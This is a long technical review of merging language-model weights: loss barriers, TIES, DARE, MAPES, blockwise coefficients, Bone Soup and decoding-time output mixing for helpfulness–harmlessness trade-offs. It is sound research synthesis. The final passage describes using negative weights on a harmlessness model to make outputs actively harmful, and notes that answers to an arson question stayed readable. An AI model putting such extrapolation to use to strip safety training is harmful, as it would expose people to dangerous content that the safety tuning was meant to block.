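A later split also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split. The barriers were almost identical, so the result comes from the shared early phase.

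### Pretrained and random starts

Fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained model resembles a very late split, except that the training data also changes at that point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this case with ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays. Two models fine-tuned on the same data generally had no barrier between them, and some of the averages did slightly better than either endpoint. Two models trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, which was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights.

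Distance explains only part of this contrast. The two randomly started models ended up 4.6 times as far apart as the two fine-tuned ones on clip art but only 1.3 times as far apart on X-rays, where the randomly started pair still had a barrier between them. On X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues also found a small barrier within a single run, between the best and final versions of a randomly started model, but none between those of a fine-tuned model.

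They also averaged models fine-tuned on different kinds of images, such as photographs and clip art. Accuracy rose in the middle of the path, which is encouraging for endpoints with different training data. But all these models sorted images into the same 345 categories, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness models may learn to give different answers to the same prompt.

### Two running policies with similar goals

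*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe loss of behavior partway between two policies (networks that choose a robot's movements) that shared a random start. Both policies learned MO-Cheetah, a simulated running task, through soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that also rewards varied behavior. Each learned from the preferences of a different simulated teacher. Teacher A put 60 percent of the weight on speed and 40 percent on saving effort, and teacher B did the reverse.

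The table gives each teacher's average score for the interpolated policies, with the standard deviation over five seeds. λ is the share of the policy trained for teacher B.

| λ | Teacher A's score | Teacher B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 ± 549 | 1,485 ± 360 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 ± 42 | 636 ± 28 |
| 0.5 | 820 ± 65 | 498 ± 44 |
| 0.6 | 896 ± 180 | 546 ± 119 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 ± 299 | 1,548 ± 195 |

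Both teachers' scores fall and then rise together between λ = 0.2 and 0.8, so this is not a trade-off. At the midpoint, each score is about a third of its value at λ = 0.2 or 0.8. The table omits the endpoints, so it doesn't directly show that the midpoint is worse than both endpoints.

Adikari and colleagues found better compromises by training six policies directly on different mixtures of the two learned rewards. The best compromise scored 4,886 on a measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher. By the same formula, the average scores in the table come to about 605 at the midpoint and 1,841 at λ = 0.8. The comparison favors the directly trained policies because their figure comes from their best episodes, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

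Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if the fine-tuned models remain in one connected region. Their result fits the image experiments, in which starting from identical random weights was not enough either. However, they didn't repeat the test from a pretrained policy, so their result can't show that pretraining would have prevented the loss.

### Separate groups from one pretrained model

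Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model don't always stay connected. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied copies of BERT, an early text model, fine-tuned for three classification tasks. Copies for the same task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial weights of a small classification layer added to the model.

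In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Checking whether they contain the same words often gives the right answer, but it fails for "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse." Juneja and colleagues ranked the copies on a diagnostic test designed to make this shortcut fail, then interpolated between pairs drawn from the five best and five worst.

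Pairs from the same group were well connected, but there was often a large barrier between a copy that relied on the shortcut and one that didn't. Loss on ordinary test sentences rose in the middle of the path, and accuracy fell. Training had therefore led copies of one pretrained model to different strategies for the same task, and averaging their weights often worked worse than using either copy.

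To sort all the copies into groups, Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between two copies. This detects local rises in loss that a comparison with the endpoints alone can miss, such as one on a path that is mostly below the endpoints' average. The groups predicted scores on the diagnostic test much better than the flatness of the loss around each model did. A paraphrase-detection task also produced separate groups, but outliers were extremely rare in a grammar task.

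More training didn't reliably bring the groups together. On the paraphrase task, some shortcut-using copies near the boundary moved toward the other group, but copies near the center of either group became more firmly part of it. Neuron reordering, one of the symmetries discussed under the counterexamples, probably doesn't explain the barriers, because a matching algorithm found the neurons already aligned. The algorithm could have missed a better arrangement, though.

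*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* claims to prove that a chat model and a reasoning model trained from one pretrained checkpoint must be linearly connected, so the loss between them can't be much higher than that of the worse endpoint. The BERT results undercut this proof because the BERT copies also came from one checkpoint, so a shared origin can't be enough to guarantee linear connection in general. Even if the bound held, an intermediate model could still be about as bad as the worse endpoint.

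It is less clear how often alignment training creates such groups. BERT is tiny by current standards, and each copy started slightly differently because of its new classification layer. Preference-training runs that begin from the same chat model don't have that difference, but their different rewards could push them toward different strategies more strongly than a random seed does.

### Between instruction-following and reasoning models

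Several recent experiments interpolate between a model that answers directly and one trained to write out long reasoning first. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with two pairs of Qwen3 models, one pair with 4 billion parameters per model and the other with 30 billion. They expected trouble because the distance between the models in each pair was 7.9 percent of the direct model's norm for the smaller pair and 3.8 percent for the larger. In two successful merges from earlier work, it was 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

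Accuracy on mathematics problems and the number of tokens per answer generally rose with the reasoning model's share, and no intermediate model collapsed. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, also did not drop much.

Lan and colleagues randomly removed half of the parameter differences between the two models and doubled the rest to compensate. The resulting model lost nearly all ability to use language. It is exactly as far from the reasoning model as the direct model is, because each removed difference leaves a parameter one full difference short of its value in the reasoning model, and each doubled difference overshoots that value by the same amount. Moving the same distance along the straight line between the two trained models was harmless, which shows how unusual that path is.

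As the reasoning model's share, λ, increased, accuracy and answer length changed slowly at first, then rose rapidly between about 0.6 and 0.7. Lan and colleagues tested this range in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. For the larger pair, most of the improvement on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, significant improvement began only around 0.69.

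*OckBench* (2025) reports a similar transition for the 4-billion-parameter pair. It divides the path into three stages and places the start of stable reasoning at λ = 0.6.

Past the transition, an interpolated model could suit some users better than either the direct or the reasoning model. The smaller mixture at λ = 0.8 and the larger one at 0.7 were more accurate than the reasoning models they came from and used fewer tokens. Lan and colleagues propose that interpolating toward the direct model approximates stopping reasoning training earlier, before extra training makes answers longer without making them more accurate. They acknowledge that this hypothesis has no rigorous mathematical basis and that Qwen's developers did not produce the reasoning models by training the direct ones further.

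Creative writing scores fell for mixtures at certain values of λ, mainly because the answers mixed the two models' styles, and some contained stray reasoning tags. Human evaluators found no corresponding decline in the writing itself, so an automatic score can fall partway between two models even when the ability it is meant to measure is intact.

Average reasoning length can also hide the fact that a model has stopped reasoning in some answers. If the average is 1,000 tokens, every answer may contain 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or half may contain 2,000 and the rest none. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) separates these cases by counting how often the model reasons and measuring the length only when it does. When a version of Olmo3 summarized text, raising the merge ratio from 0 to 0.75 shortened the average reasoning from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens.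 All answers still contained reasoning, so the average fell only because the reasoning became shorter. The summary score rose from 89.0 to 92.4, but this doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better, because the merge ratio also changed how well the model was adapted to the task.

### How a smooth change produces a sudden switch

Suppose a model can begin an answer in only two ways, by reasoning or by answering at once. The direct model's logit for reasoning is 3 below its logit for answering, and the reasoning model's is 2 above. If the logits change linearly along the path, the gap at merge weight λ is

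gap(λ) = −3 + 5λ

The gap is zero at λ = 0.6. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the token with the highest logit, the model never reasons at λ = 0.59 and always does at λ = 0.61, even though the gap has moved only from −0.05 to 0.05.

Sampling from the probabilities makes the switch more gradual. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the endpoints disagree, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation with a gap ten times as large, from −30 to 20.

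| λ | Greedy choice | Chance of reasoning, gap from −3 to 2 | Chance of reasoning, gap from −30 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer at once | 4.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | answer at once | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.59 | answer at once | 48.8% | 37.8% |
| 0.61 | reason | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | reason | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 | reason | 88.1% | almost 100% |

If the gap changes linearly with λ, the chance goes from 10 to 90 percent over a range of λ equal to about 4.4 divided by the total change in the gap. When the gap changes by 50, that range is about 0.09 wide. Endpoints that assign very high probability to opposite choices therefore produce a sharp switch even when the model samples its answers.

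Harder benchmarks may have improved later in the Qwen3 sweeps because their solutions are longer. One switch at the start of an answer would not by itself explain the delay. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts success on 10-step problems from 35 to 90 percent, and on 100-step problems from almost zero to 37 percent. To solve half of the problems, the model needs p of about 0.933 for 10 steps and 0.993 for 100 steps, so the harder set improves only at a higher λ.

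Different prompts can also have different thresholds. Suppose two endpoints differ on whether to refuse each of a thousand borderline requests, and the points at which the greedy choice flips are spread evenly from λ = 0.2 to 0.8. The overall refusal rate then changes in a nearly straight line, although the response to each request flips all at once. A developer who looked only at the average would not see that a small adjustment to λ can reverse the model's response to a particular request. Similarly, the solve rate of Zheng and colleagues' code models stayed flat while results on individual problems changed.

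### Telling a barrier from a threshold

Measuring loss on a fixed set of texts or images can distinguish the two kinds of failure. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token or class. It is a convex function of the logits, so averaging two models' logits never gives a loss above the average of their losses. A barrier in cross-entropy loss therefore proves that averaging the weights produced logits that differ from the average of the two models' logits.

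Classification error has a similar limit. If both endpoints give the correct class the highest logit, so does any average of their logits, which means the average can be wrong only where at least one endpoint is wrong. The ResNet-20 networks that Frankle and colleagues trained misclassify about 8.3 percent of images, so averaging two copies' logits could not push the error above about 16.6 percent. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90 percent of the time, so the collapse they found between copies split at initialization was a barrier in weight space. The failures in the other image experiments and in BERT, where the loss itself showed a barrier, were also barriers in weight space.

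The jumps between direct and reasoning models look like thresholds, because they occur where the endpoints behave differently and performance improves instead of collapsing. But Lan and colleagues measured benchmark scores rather than loss on fixed texts, so their results don't rule out a small barrier as well.

Mixed formats can also arise without a barrier, even if both endpoints always format their answers correctly. If a mixture starts an answer in one model's style and continues in the other's, it is then extending text that neither endpoint would have produced. The endpoints may rank different next tokens highest after that text, and the guarantee for averaged logits applies only when they rank the same one highest.

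The cause of the loss in the running policies is less certain. The policies may have learned gaits that are out of step, so that one moves a leg forward where the other moves it back. Averaging their movements would then fail too, so the loss might not be caused by averaging the weights. Running the robot on the averaged movements would test this. If it ran well, the fault would lie in averaging the weights.

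It is similarly unclear whether there was a loss barrier between the RL-trained mathematics models that Wu and colleagues merged, because faulty answer extraction may have lowered the merged models' scores. Comparing the loss of the endpoints and the merged model on the same written solutions would show whether there was one.

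## Tests of remedies: resolving sign conflicts, separate weights per layer, and models trained to be merged

An interpolated model can underperform because the endpoints' changes cancel out, or because a single merge weight suits some layers and not others. The endpoints may also merge poorly because neither was trained to be merged. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, but they have tested most of them on models with separate skills rather than models trained on competing rewards.

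### Sign conflicts and TIES

A parameter has a sign conflict when one endpoint's delta raises it and the other's lowers it. In the made-up example below, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model have each changed four parameters. Both changed the first two a lot, in opposite directions, so averaging nearly cancels those changes.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
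| Helpfulness delta | 8 | −7 | 4 | −1 |
| Harmlessness delta | −6 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness delta, trimmed | 8 | −7 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmlessness delta, trimmed | −6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method to prevent this cancellation. It first trims each delta by setting the smallest changes to zero. The default keeps the largest 20 percent, but the example keeps three of the four. For each parameter, TIES then adds the remaining changes and takes the sign of the sum, which is positive for parameter 1 (8 − 6). It averages only the nonzero changes with that sign, so parameter 1 moves by 8 instead of 1. To produce the merged model, TIES multiplies the combined delta by a scaling factor and adds it to the starting model.

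TIES therefore discards the smaller of two opposing changes. That is reasonable if parameter 1 matters for helpfulness but barely affects harmlessness. But if both rewards are equally sensitive to it, the best even compromise under the quadratic model is the plain average, a value of 1, and TIES overshoots to the helpfulness model's value. When two rewards apply to the same prompts, opposing changes may reflect the trade-off between them.

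Sign election is also poorly suited to adjusting the trade-off gradually. If the merge weights count in the vote, the helpfulness model determines the sign of parameter 1 when its share λ satisfies 8λ > 6(1 − λ), or λ above about 0.43. At that point, the parameter jumps from −6 to 8. Average scores could still change smoothly, because different parameters switch at different values of λ.

### DARE's random dropping

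DARE (drop and rescale) sets each change in a delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. Suppose p = 0.5, and DARE keeps parameters 1 and 3 of the helpfulness delta and parameters 2 and 3 of the harmlessness delta. The resulting deltas are (16, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 18, 4, 0), and their average is (8, 9, 6, 0), which avoids both conflicts. If DARE instead keeps parameter 1 in both deltas, its values are 16 and −12, and the conflict remains.

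Over many random draws, the mean result equals the plain average. DARE relies on most changes being redundant, so that the random errors largely cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs. The errors for each parameter are large, with a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times the original change, or three times the change at p = 0.9, the setting in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026). The redundancy assumption failed badly when Lan and colleagues thinned the differences between two Qwen3 models in this way.

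Developers can also combine the two methods. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, describes a version of TIES that replaces trimming with random dropping but keeps the sign election.

### What trimming removes

To justify trimming, Yadav and colleagues tested eleven fine-tuned models and found that keeping only the largest 20 percent of each model's changes gave about the same average performance as keeping them all. They then merged models for different tasks, using settings chosen in advance. The table gives average scores for two text models (T5) and two image models (ViT). The scaled sum adds 0.4 times each model's changes to the starting model, without trimming or sign election.

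| | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Scaled sum | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| TIES | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |

TIES beats plain averaging everywhere, but on the text models the scaled sum achieves most of that gain or exceeds it. Much of the improvement on those models therefore seems to come from applying larger changes. A plain average of eight models applies only an eighth of each delta, while an average of two applies half. This is one reason to expect less from TIES with two endpoints, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the advantage of TIES is greatest with more than three deltas.

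A fixed cutoff of 20 percent also affects sparse and dense deltas differently. McClendon cites RL-trained agents for coding, tool use and memory in which training changed between 3.2 and 54.3 percent of parameters. Keeping 20 percent of all parameters discards almost two-thirds of the changes in the densest agent, while in the sparsest it keeps every real change and fills the rest of the quota with noise or zeros.

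According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), that noise can do harm, a problem it calls signal dilution. If one agent changes a parameter by 8 and the other has only a stray change of 0.01, TIES averages the two when their signs agree, which halves the useful change. When the signs disagree, it keeps all 8. DARE also shrinks changes that only one model made, because its overall scale has to stay small, such as 1/N for N models, to keep the parameters that all the models changed stable.

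One fix, RAM, averages the changes that several models share and rescales those unique to one model. McClendon found that few changes in LoRA-trained models were unique, so RAM had little to rescale. Earlier results on RL models are also mixed. TIES helped in Ren and colleagues' experiments, but elaborate methods did not fix the mathematics models that Wu and colleagues merged.

### Cases where plain averaging does as well

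*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) merged four planning models, each specialized for different operating conditions. Merging with TIES gave an average error of 22.4 to 22.5 meters, and plain weight averaging gave 21.8 to 22.3 meters, a difference within the measurement noise. Both did worse than the best single model (17.86 meters) and far worse than joint training (4.92 meters).

The paper's explanation is that the deltas had few sign conflicts because they were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.065. But orthogonality doesn't make conflicts rare, since two unrelated deltas that change every parameter disagree in sign on about half of them. Trimming removes most of the conflicts. If each delta keeps a random 20 percent of its parameters, two deltas overlap on only 4 percent of parameters and conflict on about 2 percent. TIES then has few conflicts to resolve,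 and mainly drops small changes and applies the others at full size.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested DARE, which randomly drops part of each delta, on a model that makes decisions in a single pass instead of generating text. Adding four specialists' deltas at full strength lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points and kept 42 percent of the specialists' gains. Dropping half of each delta gave similar results, with a 9.6-point loss and 44 percent of the gains kept. Dropping 90 percent kept 38 percent of the gains. Plain averaging, which adds a quarter of each delta, raised general accuracy by 1.7 points and kept 52 percent of the gains. The full-strength sum failed because the combined change was too large, and random dropping doesn't make it smaller on average.

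### MAPES and preference-weighted deltas

TIES ranks changes by size, but a large change doesn't necessarily improve the reward. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) add information about preferences. They trained four LoRA adapters with DPO, one each for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each training pair to the value on which its two answers differed most.

The merging method trims the adapters and elects signs as in TIES. It also computes a gradient for each value from 128 answer pairs, which shows how to change the starting model's weights to favor the better answers. For every parameter, the method multiplies each adapter's change by that adapter's gradient, replaces negative products with zero, divides by the largest product and adds 1. The result is a weight between 1 and 2 for that change.

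For parameter 3 in the earlier example, the changes are 4 and 2. If the gradients are 0.5 and 2, the products are 2 and 4 and the weights are 1.5 and 2. The merged change is (1.5 · 4 + 2 · 2)/3.5, or about 2.9, compared with 3 under TIES. The method has no effect on parameters 1 and 2, because only one change survives the sign election there. With two endpoints, it affects only parameters whose changes have the same sign, and sign conflicts are resolved as in TIES.

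Kim and Lee then train the merged model for another epoch, with DPO and a penalty that keeps it close to the adapters' averaged logits. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column averages five benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Model | Training after merging | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 49.18 | 38.98 | 41.18 |
| Plain average | no | 67.21 | 59.32 | 46.36 |
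| Preference-weighted merge | no | 52.46 | 45.76 | 35.70 |
| DARE with TIES | yes | 70.49 | 64.41 | 44.92 |
| TIES | yes | 72.13 | 67.80 | 47.29 |
| Preference-weighted merge | yes | 72.13 | 67.80 | 49.02 |

Without further training, the preference-weighted merge is worse than the starting model, while a plain average of the same adapters is more than 10 points better. Kim and Lee attribute the drop to combining parameters from separate training runs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain average combines the same runs. The size of the merged change may matter. For four orthogonal deltas of equal length, the plain average is half as long as each delta, while Kim and Lee's bound allows their merge to be twice as long. They report no score for TIES without further training, so the results don't show whether the preference weighting contributed to the drop.

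Even with the extra training, DARE with TIES scores below the untrained plain average, and TIES scores less than a point above it. The full method scores 1.7 points above TIES overall, but the two tie on honesty and helpfulness. The honesty percentages correspond to a test of 61 questions, so the full method's 4.9-point lead over the plain average on honesty amounts to three questions.

The full MAPES method also scored highest on harmlessness, which none of the adapters had been trained for. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harmlessness score rose from 36.97 for the starting model to 50.06 with plain averaging and 58.03 with MAPES. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 45.89 to 47.11 with plain averaging and 53.80 with MAPES. Plain averaging used only three-quarters as many training steps as MAPES.

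Kim and Lee's gradients also show that a count of sign conflicts reveals little about whether objectives compete. The four gradients did not all have the same sign on about 71 percent of the parameters they examined, whereas four random signs would disagree 87.5 percent of the time. Every pair of gradients had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.39 and 0.61, so a small enough step along their sum would improve all four values.

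MAPES produces one model rather than a range of models with different trade-offs. Kim and Lee did vary the weights of the plain average, raising one value's share from 0.25 to 0.4 and lowering the others to 0.2. Honesty, helpfulness and instruction following each scored slightly lower when their own share rose, and only truthfulness improved. The drops in honesty and helpfulness were one question each, so this is weak evidence of reversals, but it doesn't show that raising a value's weight reliably raises its score.

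### Separate merge weights for blocks of layers

One merge weight can't give every parameter its best value, as the quadratic model showed. A partial remedy is to divide the network into blocks of layers and give each its own λ. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) used four equal blocks, so merging two models requires four coefficients and merging three requires eight.

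The coefficients no longer follow from a user's preference, so someone has to search for them. Agarwal and colleagues' method, MOBO-Merge, builds and scores a few merged models, then fits a statistical model that predicts each score and its uncertainty for untested coefficients. Next, it tests the merge with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, updates its predictions and repeats this 100 times. The search used 30 percent of each benchmark's questions, and the final comparison used the other 70 percent.

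One of the models being merged specialized in following instructions and another in mathematics, with a third added for programming. The table gives the average hypervolume on the held-out questions over ten searches. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Models merged | Plain interpolation | TIES | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, Qwen3-4B | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| Two, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.104 | 0.115 | 0.106 |
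| Three, Qwen3-4B | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Three, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.063 |

With two models, using separate weights for each block raised the hypervolume by 12 percent on Qwen and 2 percent on Llama. With three models, the gains were 23 and 47 percent. A version of TIES with adjustable weights did best in three of the four cases.

These gains depend on a good search. The best blockwise front can't be worse than the plain one, because plain interpolation is the special case in which all blocks have the same coefficient. But when Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 settings at random, blockwise interpolation did worse than plain interpolation on Llama, at 0.088 against 0.102 for two models and 0.029 against 0.037 for three. For plain interpolation between two models, random search did about as well as guided search.

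Testing one plain merge took about 4 minutes for two Qwen models and 9 minutes for three Llama models on a single GPU, so a search of 100 steps takes roughly 7 to 15 hours. The search produces a set of compromises, so a developer doesn't have to repeat it for each user. Changing an endpoint or adding an objective does require a new search. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of earlier search methods in *From Parameter to Representation*. They avoid the search by correcting the merged network's final-layer features with a matrix they calculate directly, which they tested on image classifiers.

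Blockwise weights address differences in curvature between layers. They can't give two parameters in the same block different weights when they need them, and they don't ensure that the network works between the endpoints. The test used published models from different developers and benchmarks for separate skills, so it doesn't show how much blockwise weights would help when interpolating between helpfulness and harmlessness.

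### Bone Soup: endpoints trained on mixed rewards

Bone Soup trains each endpoint on a mixture of rewards, as SAGE does. One objective gets a share b, and with n objectives each of the others gets q = (1 − b)/(n − 1). The method then looks for merge weights that make the endpoints' reward mixtures add up to the user's preference:

μ_i = bλ_i + q(1 − λ_i), which gives λ_i = (μ_i − q)/(b − q)

For two objectives and b = 0.6, this becomes λ = (μ − 0.4)/0.2. A user with μ = 0.5 gets an even average, and one with μ = 0.6 gets the first endpoint. A user with μ = 0.7 gets weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which lie outside the range of ordinary interpolation.

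Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, illustrate the method with the two-reward example introduced earlier, in which r₁ peaks at (1, 1) and r₂ at (3, −1). The mixed rewards peak at (1.8, −0.455) and (2.2, −0.714). For μ = 0.7, the merged model is

1.5 · (1.8, −0.455) − 0.5 · (2.2, −0.714) ≈ (1.6, −0.325)

The true optimum is (1.6, −0.263). Ordinary interpolation with λ = μ gives (1.6, 0.4), which is much further from the optimum. The same calculation for other preferences gives the shortfalls below, measured in the user's combined reward. The middle column uses the best possible λ for the single-reward endpoints.

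| Weight μ on r₁ | Single-reward endpoints, λ = μ | Single-reward endpoints, best λ | Bone Soup, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.257 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.836 | 0.288 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.098 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.874 |
| Average over all μ | 0.508 | 0.156 | 0.091 |

Bone Soup is nearly exact for balanced preferences, even compared with a perfectly calibrated dial. It does badly for users who care about only one reward, because matching their preferences requires extrapolating far beyond its two endpoints.

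Xie and colleagues also prove that Bone Soup beats interpolation with λ = μ whenever

|μ − ½| < ½√(2b² − 2b + 1)

For b = 0.6, this covers preferences from about 0.14 to 0.86. The theorem assumes that each reward has the same curvature in every direction and that the two curvatures differ. Under these assumptions, ordinary interpolation is only miscalibrated, so the theorem shows an advantage over interpolation with an uncorrected coefficient but does not show a better front. The two-reward example does show a better front, because its second reward curves more steeply in one direction than in the other.

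### Bone Soup against plain interpolation

*Bone Soups* used PPO to train LLaMA-2-7B for the first three trade-offs in the table and the smaller T5-Large for the others. Short runs with a fifth of the training steps were enough to choose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each cell in the table gives the hypervolume.

| Trade-off | Plain interpolation | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
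| Helpfulness and humor | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and preferred style of summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup also gave more reliable control over the trade-off. The controllability score is the fraction of all pairs of preference settings in which both rewards change in the intended direction. Plain interpolation scored 0.84, so about one pair in six failed this test, while Bone Soup scored 1.00.

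Solving for the merge weights is essential. Keeping the mixed-reward endpoints but setting λ = μ produced a worse front for factuality and completeness than plain interpolation. With b = 0.6, this shortcut limits the reachable targets to between 0.4 and 0.6, so even a user who wants only factuality gets a fairly balanced model. The exact reward mixture seems less important, since eight randomly chosen mixtures for the three question-answering rewards all ranked above plain interpolation.

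Some of Bone Soup's improvement may come from something other than better merging. The method also pushes each merged model further from the starting model, by 10 to 50 percent of its delta, a step that the paper doesn't describe for plain interpolation. This step improved the front in the helpfulness–harmlessness test. Training on mixed rewards was also more stable. The KL divergence of the model trained only for factuality rose faster and reached the stopping limit sooner, and that model ended up less factual than the one trained on a mixture. Some of the gain could therefore come from better endpoints, which would help any merging method.

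### Training across sampled preferences

A conditional policy takes the preference weights as an input, so one training run covers many compromises. To build one from interpolated model weights, a developer can draw random preference weights μ at each training step, form the model θ₀ + Σμ_iδ_i and train it on the μ-weighted reward. By the chain rule, the gradient for δ_i is μ_i times the gradient for the merged model. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a step changes the helpfulness delta about 2.3 times as much as the harmlessness delta.

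Training models to be merged addresses barriers and nonlinear effects more directly than the other remedies, because a bad model in the middle of the path lowers the reward during training. It also calibrates the dial, since training uses λ = μ throughout. Karouzos and Aletras's jointly trained adapters follow this approach, and their equal-weight compromise outperformed direct training on Qwen3.5-9B. Wu, Yang and colleagues cite PaLoRA, which also samples preferences during training, but they object that such methods take too much compute and require the full training pipeline. Developers can't apply this remedy to existing endpoints.

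Even with joint training, every compromise must lie on a straight line in weight space. In the two-reward example, the line that minimizes the average shortfall over all preferences runs from about (3, −1.18) to (1, 0.27). Its average shortfall is 0.054, compared with 0.091 for Bone Soup. A user who cares only about r₁ still has a shortfall of 0.53, while a model trained for r₁ alone would have none.

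## Weight interpolation compared with mixing outputs at decoding time

The remedies described so far change how developers train the endpoint models or average their weights. Developers can also run the endpoints unchanged and average their logits for each next token. Under KL regularization, this output mixing has a stronger theoretical justification than weight interpolation, but it takes more compute. Several studies have applied both methods to the same endpoints.

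### The first head-to-head tests

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD), which mixes outputs for several rewards, and used interpolation as its main baseline. In two of its tasks, the endpoints were copies of LLaMA-2-7B, each trained by PPO for a single reward. The rewards were quality and faithfulness for summaries of Reddit posts, and helpfulness, harmlessness and humor for assistant dialogue. In the third task, the endpoints were copies of Alpaca-7B trained on safety data, one for better answers and one for safer answers. Their training used DPO and three variants that replace the KL penalty with other measures of divergence. Both methods set λ = μ.

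Output mixing generally gave the better front on all three tasks. In the paper's best-known result, it earned a 12.8 percent higher reward than interpolation when the three assistant objectives were weighted equally. The table gives the μ-weighted scores from that experiment. The last column gives the best single endpoint's score under the same weights, calculated from the endpoints' own scores.

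| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | Output mixing | Interpolation | Best single endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
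| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The 12.8 percent gain is the increase from 0.39 to 0.44. A percentage means little here because the reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 1 to all of them would leave every comparison unchanged but shrink the gain to 3.6 percent. Output mixing does better at seven of the ten settings, and interpolation does better at the other three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

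At every setting, the interpolated model scores higher on helpfulness than the output mixture and lower on harmlessness and humor. So averaging weights gives the helpfulness model more influence than averaging logits with the same coefficients. Part of this gap is a calibration error, and choosing λ on held-out prompts might remove some of it.

At all ten settings, one of the endpoints would give the user a higher weighted reward than either mixture. With equal preferences, the humor model alone scores 0.66. The mixtures may still be good compromises, because the product rule maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, and the endpoints may have drifted further from the starting model. The paper doesn't measure the mixtures' KL divergence, so the size of this effect is unknown. But for the user with equal preferences, the choice between the two methods matters much less than whether to mix at all.

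Direct training gave a better front than output mixing for harmlessness and humor, and a slightly better one on the safety data with the standard KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, output mixing was generally better.

### Negative weights and models of different sizes

Mixing weights can be negative as long as they sum to one. Weights of 2 on the helpfulness model and −1 on the harmlessness model are meant to produce an answer that is helpful and actively harmful. On the safety endpoints, moving the weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4) lowered the output mixture's harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and its answers to a question about arson remained readable. The interpolated model also gave a readable answer at (2, −1), but from (3, −2) onward it only repeated one word.

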